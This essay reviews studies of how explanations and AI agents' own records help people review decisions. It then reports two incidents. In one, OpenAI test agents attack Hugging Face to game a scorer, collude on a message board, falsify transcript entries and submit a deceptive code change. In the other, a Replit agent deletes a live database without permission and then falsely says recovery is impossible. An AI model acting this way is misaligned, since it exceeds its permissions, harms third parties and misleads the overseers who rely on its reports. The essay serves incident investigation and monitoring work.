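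Jansson and colleagues also compared the single agent with a team of specialized agents, running each version 30 times on each of the two failures. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost 0.75 Swedish kronor per report, while the team took about 130 seconds and cost at least twice as much. Participants preferred the single agent's report for one failure and the team's for the other. The single agent also reached the same conclusion more consistently, though this doesn't show that the conclusion was correct.

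Nobody had independently established the true cause of either failure, so the ratings of correctness were opinions. The researchers also didn't time engineers diagnosing the same failures by hand. The agent took 40 seconds to write a report, but an engineer still had to read it, open the logs and decide whether to believe it.

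## Timed studies of people reviewing AI decisions

Researchers have timed people reviewing AI decisions with and without explanations, though nobody timed the engineers at Westermo. People diagnosed failed coding agents and checked web agents faster when they had more than the raw log. In the more realistic of two experiments with fraud analysts, showing a model's top features beside its risk score slowed the analysts down. Accuracy improved clearly only in the coding study, where the explanation contained the answer participants had to give.

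### Reports on failed coding runs

Joshi collected 32 failures from 87 runs of a coding agent built on GPT-4. A separate program, also built on GPT-4, turned logs of failed runs into reports. Each report had a diagram of the run, a written account of the cause and recommendations for fixing it.

Ten of the 20 participants were software developers, and the other ten worked in product management, design or data annotation. Each person diagnosed one failure from the raw log, one from the log plus a chatbot's explanation, and one from a report. They also proposed fixes, which two experts rated.

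| Group and measure | Raw log | Log and chatbot | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: time | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Developers: accuracy on the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: quality of the fix (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Developers: confidence (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Others: time | 12.8 min | 7.1 min | 4.2 min |
| Others: accuracy on the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
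| Others: quality of the fix (1 to 5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Others: confidence (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The gains were large for both developers and non-developers. Non-developers with a report were twice as fast as developers with the raw log, and much more accurate.

However, the report stated the cause and recommended a fix, which is what the test asked for, so a participant could do well by copying. The experiment shows that people can read a good diagnosis quickly, but not that they would notice a bad one, because Joshi didn't include any deliberately false reports. Some reports may have been wrong by accident, since the software that sorted the failures into categories got 6 of the 32 wrong, but Joshi doesn't say whether participants saw any of those.

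The sample was also small. Each person saw one failure per condition, so each figure in the table comes from ten diagnoses, and one unusually hard failure could shift it. Ten answers that are each marked right or wrong can't average 42%, so Joshi must have given partial credit, but the paper doesn't explain how.

Many of the 32 failures in Joshi's study were probably easier to explain than the false premises in Zhao and colleagues' coding runs. In 18 of them, the agent ran out of attempts without making progress, and Joshi had limited some runs to only one or two attempts. A low limit can cause such a failure, and raising it can be the fix.

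The paper also contradicts itself about the other failures. Its table lists one planning failure out of 32, but the discussion says that 43.8% were planning failures and recommends better prompts. That percentage is 14 of the 32, the total for every category except running out of attempts. Joshi probably counted all 14 as planning failures, although in nine of them the agent had misunderstood the problem. The mistake doesn't affect the timings, but it could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

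A separate program wrote the reports after the runs, so the experiment tests automated diagnosis more than decision records. It doesn't show whether the coding agent's own reasons would have helped anyone.

### Evidence pages for web agents

Someone who sends an agent to search the web usually wants to check its answer rather than diagnose its whole run. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent returns an address. It sorted by price and applied the student filter but searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The log contains this mistake, along with every scroll and failed click.

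In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) measured how much of such a log a reader needs. In 96 runs by web agents, they marked as evidence each step that helped to trace or verify the answer. A run had 12.3 steps on average, of which 3.1 (25%) were evidence. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

HANSEL is a tool that uses GPT-5.4 to pick out the web pages that support an agent's answer. It opens each one as a live page, restores the agent's search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. A user who notices that the agent searched for the wrong city, for example, can correct it on the page and see the new results. The tool found 86% of the pages that the researchers had labeled as evidence, and 80% of the pages it chose had that label.

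Fourteen people then each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary chat interface for the other four. The ordinary interface showed the answer and links to the sites the agent had visited, and both interfaces included the step-by-step log. Participants had five minutes to accept or correct each answer.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
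| Time, when the participant's final answer was correct | 167.7 s | 130.4 s |
| Correct final answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is fairly convincing because it was about the same after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, and when they included all 112 trials. Screen recordings suggest that checks took longer with the ordinary interface because participants often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. They finished only 2 of 42 successful checks without leaving the ordinary interface, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL.

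The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants gave the correct answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. An experiment would need roughly 700 trials per condition to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. HANSEL may therefore help people catch errors, have no effect, or make them slightly worse at catching errors.

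A researcher was present throughout and had asked for correct answers, so participants probably checked more carefully than they would at home. Even so, when the agent was wrong, participants using HANSEL also gave a wrong final answer about a third of the time.

### Higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

People use their confidence to decide when to stop checking and whether to ask for help. If their confidence rises more than their accuracy, they may let more mistakes through.

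Suppose the shop's employees review the refund agent's decisions and refer any they doubt to a supervisor, who always gets them right. The agent makes 100 wrong decisions. At the error rates in the HANSEL experiment, employees would miss 39 with the ordinary interface and 32 with the evidence pages. If they doubt half of the 39 and refer them, about 20 errors remain. If the evidence pages make them so confident that they refer only a fifth of the 32, about 26 remain. The shop would then make more mistakes with the evidence pages, even though its employees' own judgments were more accurate. These referral rates are invented, as the experiment did not measure them.

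Some of the extra confidence may be justified, since a person who has seen the right listing on the right page has good reason to believe the answer. Testing this would require comparing people's confidence when they were right with their confidence when they were wrong, but Zhang, Hwang and Nam report only average confidence for each interface. They noticed that some participants accepted the answer after checking that the agent had taken the expected steps, without checking whether those steps were correct.

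*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, says that overreliance usually means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was correct. Some remedies, such as making people think before they see the model's answer, reduced overreliance but didn't make people better at telling when to trust the model.

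*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two ways of helping people check AI-generated answers against a document. Some participants saw passages retrieved from the document, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both groups were faster than people who had only the document, with no overall loss of accuracy. But people with the written explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting the AI's errors. For answers that combined several facts, accuracy was slightly lower with either aid than with the document alone.

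In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took longest with the most persuasive explanations, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. The style of explanation affected how often people followed a model's prediction but not how accurate their decisions were.

### Fraud analysts and top features

Fraud analysts offer a more realistic test because reviewing a model's uncertain cases is their job. At one online retailer, a model gives each card payment a risk score. The retailer's system approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review most of those in between.

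*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations helped three of these analysts. They reviewed payments first with only the transaction data, then with the model's score as well, and finally also with the six features that had influenced the score most. LIME, SHAP or a similar method, TreeInterpreter, identified the features. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions.

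| What the analysts saw | 2021: time | 2021: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 59.5 s | 62.0% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 44.6 s | 51.0% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 45.7 s | 59.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 43.0 s | 56.5% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 50.3 s | 58.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 11.6% |
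| Data, score and random features | – | – | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 9.7% |

In 2021, the score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy and took little extra time, but the gain over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were. The result therefore didn't establish that a retailer should always show an explanation with the score.

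In 2022, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding an explanation slowed them by 6 to 16 seconds and didn't significantly improve any measure of their decisions. The slowdown was statistically significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter but not for LIME.

### Why the realistic design changed the result

The 2021 experiment used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. The real share among reviewed payments was 15%, which the 2022 experiment kept. This matters because accuracy depends on the mix:

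accuracy = f × (share of fraud caught) + (1 − f) × (share of genuine payments approved)

Here f is the share of payments that are fraudulent. In 2021, analysts with only the transaction data caught 35.9% of the fraud and approved 84.3% of the genuine payments. With LIME, they caught 27.0% and approved 89.9%. Which condition is more accurate overall depends on f. If f is 50%, analysts with only the data are slightly more accurate (60% against 58%). If f is 15% and these rates stay the same, analysts with LIME are more accurate (80% against 77%).

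The mix can't fully explain the difference between the experiments. The same calculation gives 72% for the score alone, which is still the lowest figure, whereas the score improved accuracy in 2022. Analysts may have behaved differently when fraud was as rare as they were used to. Chance could also have contributed, since the 2021 experiment had only 200 payments in each of its first two conditions.

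Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well analysts do this job. With 15% of payments fraudulent, an analyst who approved every payment would catch no fraud but still be 85% accurate, which is better than every result in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

In their calculation, approving a genuine $100 order is worth $400, because the customer is expected to spend another $300 later. Blocking it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, so it costs 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80. Missing a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. Suppose there are 85 genuine and 15 fraudulent orders of $100 each. Approving everything would lose

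(15 × $300) / (85 × $400) = 13.2%

of the possible revenue, more than in any of the 2022 conditions. LIME had the highest accuracy in that experiment and also the highest losses, though the differences in losses between the explanations weren't statistically significant.

The 2022 experiment also let analysts refer suspicious payments to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers assumed that the colleague always decided correctly and added a ten-minute penalty for each referral. Analysts referred 5.9% of payments when they had only the data and 2.2% when they also had the score. The penalty therefore added an average of 35 seconds per payment without the score and 13 seconds with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. Without the penalty, analysts still took longer per payment with SHAP explanations (48 seconds) than with the score (38 seconds).

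The study also added fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the transaction. Analysts rated this information much lower, but their decisions were about as good as with real explanations. The real explanations seem to have contained little that analysts could use.

The real explanations made analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and 27% to 36% with an explanation. But they didn't refer significantly fewer payments, so the extra confidence may not have changed what they did.

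Both experiments had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order. In the 2022 experiment, SHAP was the first type of explanation they saw and the fake explanations, which used random features, were the last, so practice could explain why reviews with SHAP took longer. The analysts also got no feedback during the experiment, though it might have taught them to use the explanations. Even so, the 2022 result deserves more weight because the payments, choices and costs were closer to those in the real job.

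### Newer work in fraud and security

Language models can now turn lists of features into sentences. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts had complained that SHAP charts were slow to interpret. The developers added short written summaries, which might mention "a sudden spike in inflows", and analysts said they could form a first hypothesis sooner. This feedback is useful, but it is based on the analysts' impressions rather than measured times.

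Other recent systems produce something closer to a decision record. The system in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) stores an agent's tool calls, feature attributions and written reasons. No fraud analysts took part in the evaluation, so it couldn't show whether the records make reviews faster or better. The paper warns companies not to treat a written reason as evidence of a good decision.

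*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) gives another example, an agent that investigates credit-card fraud. Its developers tested it on 500 investigations, mainly for how well it recovered evidence, whether its reasoning was consistent and how many tokens it used. The review argues that systems like this also need tests of whether their reports help analysts and whether analysts trust them too much.

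Security teams also have large numbers of alerts to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a few experiments with people. HuntGPT, a 2023 tool that combines feature attributions with a chatbot, reduced investigation time by 37% in a small evaluation. Microsoft reported gains in speed and accuracy from a randomized trial of its Security Copilot, but the company was testing its own product and the trial wasn't blinded. In a field study, 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months, often to understand a command, but the study doesn't show whether their investigations improved.

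### Explanations that a reader can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a person's decision only if it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is correct.

In their example, an AI says there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws its path, she can follow the line and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that most influenced the AI wouldn't let her do that.

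If checking is perfect, even a poor AI can help. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's accuracy alone. She accepts the AI's answer when it is right and solves the problem herself when it is wrong, so the accuracy of the pair is

a + (1 − a) × h

If the AI is right 10% of the time and the person is right 80% of the time, this gives a combined accuracy of 82%. Fok and Weld use the term "complementary performance" for a result that is better than either partner would achieve alone.

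But checking also takes time. If checking takes c minutes and solving the problem alone takes s minutes, the average time with the AI is c + (1 − a) × s. That is less than s only when

c < a × s

An unreliable diagnosis can be worth showing, but only if it is very quick to check. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to find the failed step in a log. If diagnostic software is right 14% of the time, as in the best early result on Zhang and colleagues' labeled failures, it saves her time on average only if she can check its answer in less than 84 seconds. If it is right 80% of the time, she has up to eight minutes.

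Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies. In five, explanations let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations didn't allow checking. The pair still did better than either alone in three of these, but people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves proposed the theory that explanations help when they allow checking, and they could see the results when they judged which explanations allowed it.

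The fraud experiments fit the theory. Knowing that the age of an account raised the risk score doesn't tell an analyst whether someone stole the card. The 2021 experiment is one of the 29 results, so it isn't an independent test of the theory. The 2022 experiment, which isn't among them, found no benefit, as the theory predicts. In interviews afterward, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data.

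HANSEL fits the theory only partly. Its evidence pages let people check an answer directly, and people were faster with them. But the gain in accuracy may be noise, and no one did the tasks without the agent's answer, so the experiment can't show whether a person with the agent did better than a person alone. Participants using the ordinary interface could also check answers, by opening a browser and repeating the search. HANSEL mainly made checking easier, which fits the theory's emphasis on the effort verification takes.

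We can't tell from Joshi's experiment whether the theory is right, because participants may have checked the report's diagnosis against the diagram of the run or simply believed it. Either would produce quick, accurate answers as long as the reports were correct. Under the theory, a difference would appear only when some reports are false.

A second maze example shows why the kettle record could mislead a reader. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI claims that exit B is the closest. A path to exit B proves that the exit can be reached, but a person also needs the paths to A and C to check that B is the closest. Likewise, a reader of the kettle record can't confirm that the agent looked up the right order without seeing the other one. A record that included every order matching the customer's description would be much easier to verify.

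Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters much less than verifiability for a single decision. If an explanation lets someone confirm that the answer is right, it doesn't matter whether it shows how the AI reached the answer. They limit this claim to people making decisions with an AI's advice and say that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging.

Diagnosis often involves both tasks. In the variant of the refund case where the note caused the refusal, an employee can decide whether to uphold the refusal by checking the delivery date against the policy, but an engineer looking for the cause needs a faithful explanation.

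Developers seem to want records they can check. Twelve experienced users of coding agents told Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026, *From Watching to Steering*) that they valued information about an agent's tools and intermediate steps but doubted the agents' own summaries. The researchers built a visual trace from the agent's recorded actions and found that people understood runs more accurately and efficiently with it than with ordinary logs.

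### Untested: agents' own records in real incidents

None of these experiments tested a decision record that the agent wrote as it ran. Separate software produced Joshi's reports and HANSEL's evidence pages after the run, and the fraud analysts saw feature attributions. The experiments also used prepared cases, not live incidents in which an engineer has incomplete information and customers are waiting. The HANSEL experiment included wrong answers from the agent, and the 2022 fraud experiment included fake explanations, but none of the experiments gave engineers a mix of true and false accounts written by an agent about its own failures.

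A shop could run such an experiment on past failures whose causes it had confirmed by rerunning the agent. It would randomly assign engineers to diagnose each failure from the log alone, the log with a true record, or the log with a false one. The false records should be plausible, such as one that lists the 30-day limit as the cause of the refusal when the actual cause was the note. The shop would measure how long each diagnosis took, whether it was correct and how confident the engineer was.

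It could also let engineers test their diagnoses. *AgentStepper* (2026) presents a debugger that pauses a coding agent and lets a developer change what a tool returned before the agent continues. With a similar tool for the refund agent, an engineer could replace the lookup result for order 1182 with the one for order 1240 and see whether the agent paid. Adding the debugger to each of three existing agents took about 40 lines of code changes.

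The results would show how reliable the records have to be. If a share q of records is true, showing them improves accuracy when

q × (accuracy with a true record) + (1 − q) × (accuracy with a false record) > accuracy with the log alone

In Joshi's study, developers scored 42% with the raw log and 89% with a report. If an agent's true records helped as much as those reports, and false ones always led engineers to the wrong cause, records would improve accuracy as long as more than 47% were true. A lower share would be enough if engineers could spot false records and fall back on the log, but nobody has measured how often they can.

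## Two incidents and the agents' own accounts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators worked out the agents' motives largely from what the agents wrote as they acted. A year earlier, a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a customer's live database. When the customer asked what had happened, part of the agent's answer was false, and if he had believed it, he could have lost the data for good.

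### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of them have never been solved by any of its models.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal system. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

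Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI could therefore identify the attacker from ordinary records, without any explanation from the agents.

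The motive was harder to establish. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave the fullest answer on August 26, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

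### The records and the sample

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question or rerun the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much this sample missed, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found that 15 of the messages concerned the attack but could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the sample covered about 30% of the activity.

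OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. Some of these were in the first set. In a new check of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. With the larger set, they found that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. The investigators had missed this when they searched the smaller set for deception.

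The transcripts did not record when each action happened, although any harness could have recorded this. The investigators had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example by running a command that printed the date. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The test overrepresented parts of the transcripts with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

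The investigation took six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, plus further work on the report between visits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people couldn't read them all. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behavior, such as evading security checks or helping other agents. They rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance, and other agents summarized the results. The investigators read selected passages and many of the board's messages themselves. OpenAI provided free credits for the computing, which the investigators estimate would otherwise have cost about $400,000.

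### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without solving the task. They went looking for information that would help them get past the check they expected, and hoped to find it at Hugging Face.

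An engineer reading only the action log could have seen that agents with the right answers attacked another company, but not that they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist. That false belief appeared in their written reasoning, as did the coding agent's misreading of the error about "sudo" in its own.

To measure motives, Wijk and colleagues selected 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An analysis agent read their transcripts and tagged every reason it found for joining.

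| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or the agents were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

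Nearly all the attackers had both of the top two reasons, so these counts barely show which reason mattered more. The conclusion that the scorer mattered most depends more on a second analysis, in which the agent chose one primary motive for each attacker. It chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. If a quarter of the attackers it assigned to the scorer were actually after solutions or transcripts, the two motives would be about tied. The investigators say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they didn't have time to inspect the tags carefully.

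The agents' behavior supports the same conclusion. Before the attack, they used the board mostly to make a false solution look legitimate. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about how the scorer ran. The agents already had the answer, so if that was all they needed, they had little reason to do either.

OpenAI's report gives more weight to the other motive, cheating by finding solutions online. The motive matters for prevention because hiding solutions better wouldn't stop agents that already have the flags. Telling them how the scorer worked might have removed their main reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would probably have cheated by submitting the flags. Nobody has tested either change.

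### Logs and stated reasons

Some of the findings would stand even if every chain of thought were missing, and others depend on it almost entirely.

| Finding | Main evidence | Depends on stated reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data | Records at both companies | No |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Messages and transcripts | No |
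| About 700 joined the attack | Transcripts, sorted by a model | Partly |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Chain of thought, supported by actions | Yes |
| Many of them recognized that the attack was outside their task | Chain of thought | Yes |
| They tried to fool the scorer but rarely people | Chain of thought | Yes |

Other evidence about the cause comes from the agents' behavior rather than their stated reasons. The 198 tasks that no model has solved are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. These are correlations, but they fit the explanation that agents that couldn't solve their tasks kept looking for another way to pass.

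After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its commercial coding product. OpenAI changed the harness and instructions together, so the result shows that the setup strongly affects the behavior, but not which part is responsible.

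The agents' stated reasons are fairly credible because many of them are incriminating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents that planned to falsify their recorded actions showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. The investigators aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought.

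A sentence about fooling the scorer is good evidence that the agent considered doing so, but the lack of a sentence about fooling people is much weaker evidence that it didn't consider that. The search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone. It also found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. But the investigators warn that they could have missed stronger examples, and the experiments with planted hints found that models often leave influences out of their reasoning.

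### Falsified transcripts and unreliable readers

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. An agent could make the transcript show one command while another ran. Every example the investigators found was a small, obvious test. In one, the command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The agent then noted in its reasoning that the real output hadn't come back.

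Here the agent's reasoning was accurate and the logged output was false, although the harness's entries are normally more reliable. The agent had taken control of what the harness received, so signing the log wouldn't have helped.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of larger or subtler falsification, but they couldn't rule it out.

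The agents that analyzed the transcripts introduced errors too. One initially left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

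GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of this reading, was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. It would be sensible to use a model that had no part in the incident, or at least to have one repeat the most important classifications.

Outside readers can check very little of this. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish for AI companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

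### The Replit agent's explanation

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted screenshots of its answers. The agent wrote that it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment" and had panicked when the database appeared to be empty. It also told him that he couldn't undo the damage because Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and every earlier version was gone, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

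In its account, the agent said it had run a destructive command without permission. That was true, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data. The agent also said that recovery was impossible, which was false and which Lemkin could test by pressing a button. Its claim that it had panicked can't be checked from the screenshots. People often explain their mistakes this way, so a model trained on human writing could easily produce the sentence whether or not anything like panic had affected the command.

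The false claim about rollback was the most dangerous one because a customer who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand. Masad said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation, which would explain the error. The agent was probably making a confident guess rather than trying to hide something, but the claim would have misled Lemkin either way.

Masad announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on an application couldn't delete live data. The company would also make the agent search Replit's documentation, and it was working on a mode that let customers plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These measures address the agent's permissions and information, and none depends on whether it had panicked.

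### Text written during and after the action

The reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts was part of the incident, because the model had each passage as input when it chose its next action. Each passage has a place in the sequence of actions, so investigators can compare it with what the agent had just read and what it did next. The messages on the board were part of the incident too, because other agents read them and changed their plans.

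The Replit agent generated its explanation after the incident. A model that is asked "why did you do that?" generates its answer from the question and whatever remains in its context. If the log of its actions is still there, the model can summarize it correctly and may point to a command that the engineer had overlooked. But the question can also shape the answer, since an angry customer who asks why the agent ignored him may prompt it to apologize.

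The model has less information to draw on when part of its context is gone. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents' containers, the isolated environments in which they ran, reset and returned the agents to an earlier state, but their messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. If asked why it had sent them, it would have had to infer the reason from the text, as any other reader would.

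The same would happen in the shop if the engineer waited a week, opened a new session with the refund agent and pasted in the log of the kettle refusal. The agent would probably reply that the kettle had arrived 45 days ago, because that is in the log. She would learn nothing she couldn't have read there herself, and might mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

Text written during the action isn't always faithful either, but later questions can't have changed it. An investigator should therefore preserve it before asking the agent anything, and label any later explanation with the time, the question and the context the model had.

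### Evidence for investigators

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a framework for investigating incidents involving AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Cognitive factors are faults in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding the user's request.

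They recommend that developers and deployers help investigators tell these causes apart by keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and providing them on request. Public incident reports usually lack the most useful material, such as the chain of thought, because it may be sensitive. In the Replit case, Lemkin's screenshots show how the agent explained itself afterward, but an outsider would need its instructions, the full log and its database permissions to choose among the possible causes.

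According to The Decoder's summary of METR's July 2026 proposal, investigators should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They should also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A second part of the proposal covers root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish basic facts sooner with a narrower one.

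The Hugging Face investigation covered the agents' reasoning and cooperation but not how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI studied that itself by reviewing chains of thought from past training. It found that cheating, and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents, had increased during runs that contributed to the research model. In some cases, training had rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their task. This is important evidence about the root cause, but no outside investigator has confirmed it.

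OpenAI also plans to have software monitor chains of thought as agents run, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning. It says its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so a fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's developers hadn't seen.

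The proposal from Ezell and colleagues covers which records to keep, and METR's covers what to find out from them, so the two fit together well. The Hugging Face investigation suggests some additions. Developers should record the time of every action and log tool calls from outside any environment the agent could take over. Investigators should be able to choose their own sample, because the first sample OpenAI selected left out most of the relevant activity.

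Investigators should also have a way to rerun the model under secure conditions. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the research model, but this prevented the investigators from testing the model's stated motive. With access, they could have returned an agent to the moment before it joined the attack, told it that the scorer checked only the flag, and repeated the run many times. If far fewer agents had joined, that would have been better evidence about the scorer than anything the agents had written.
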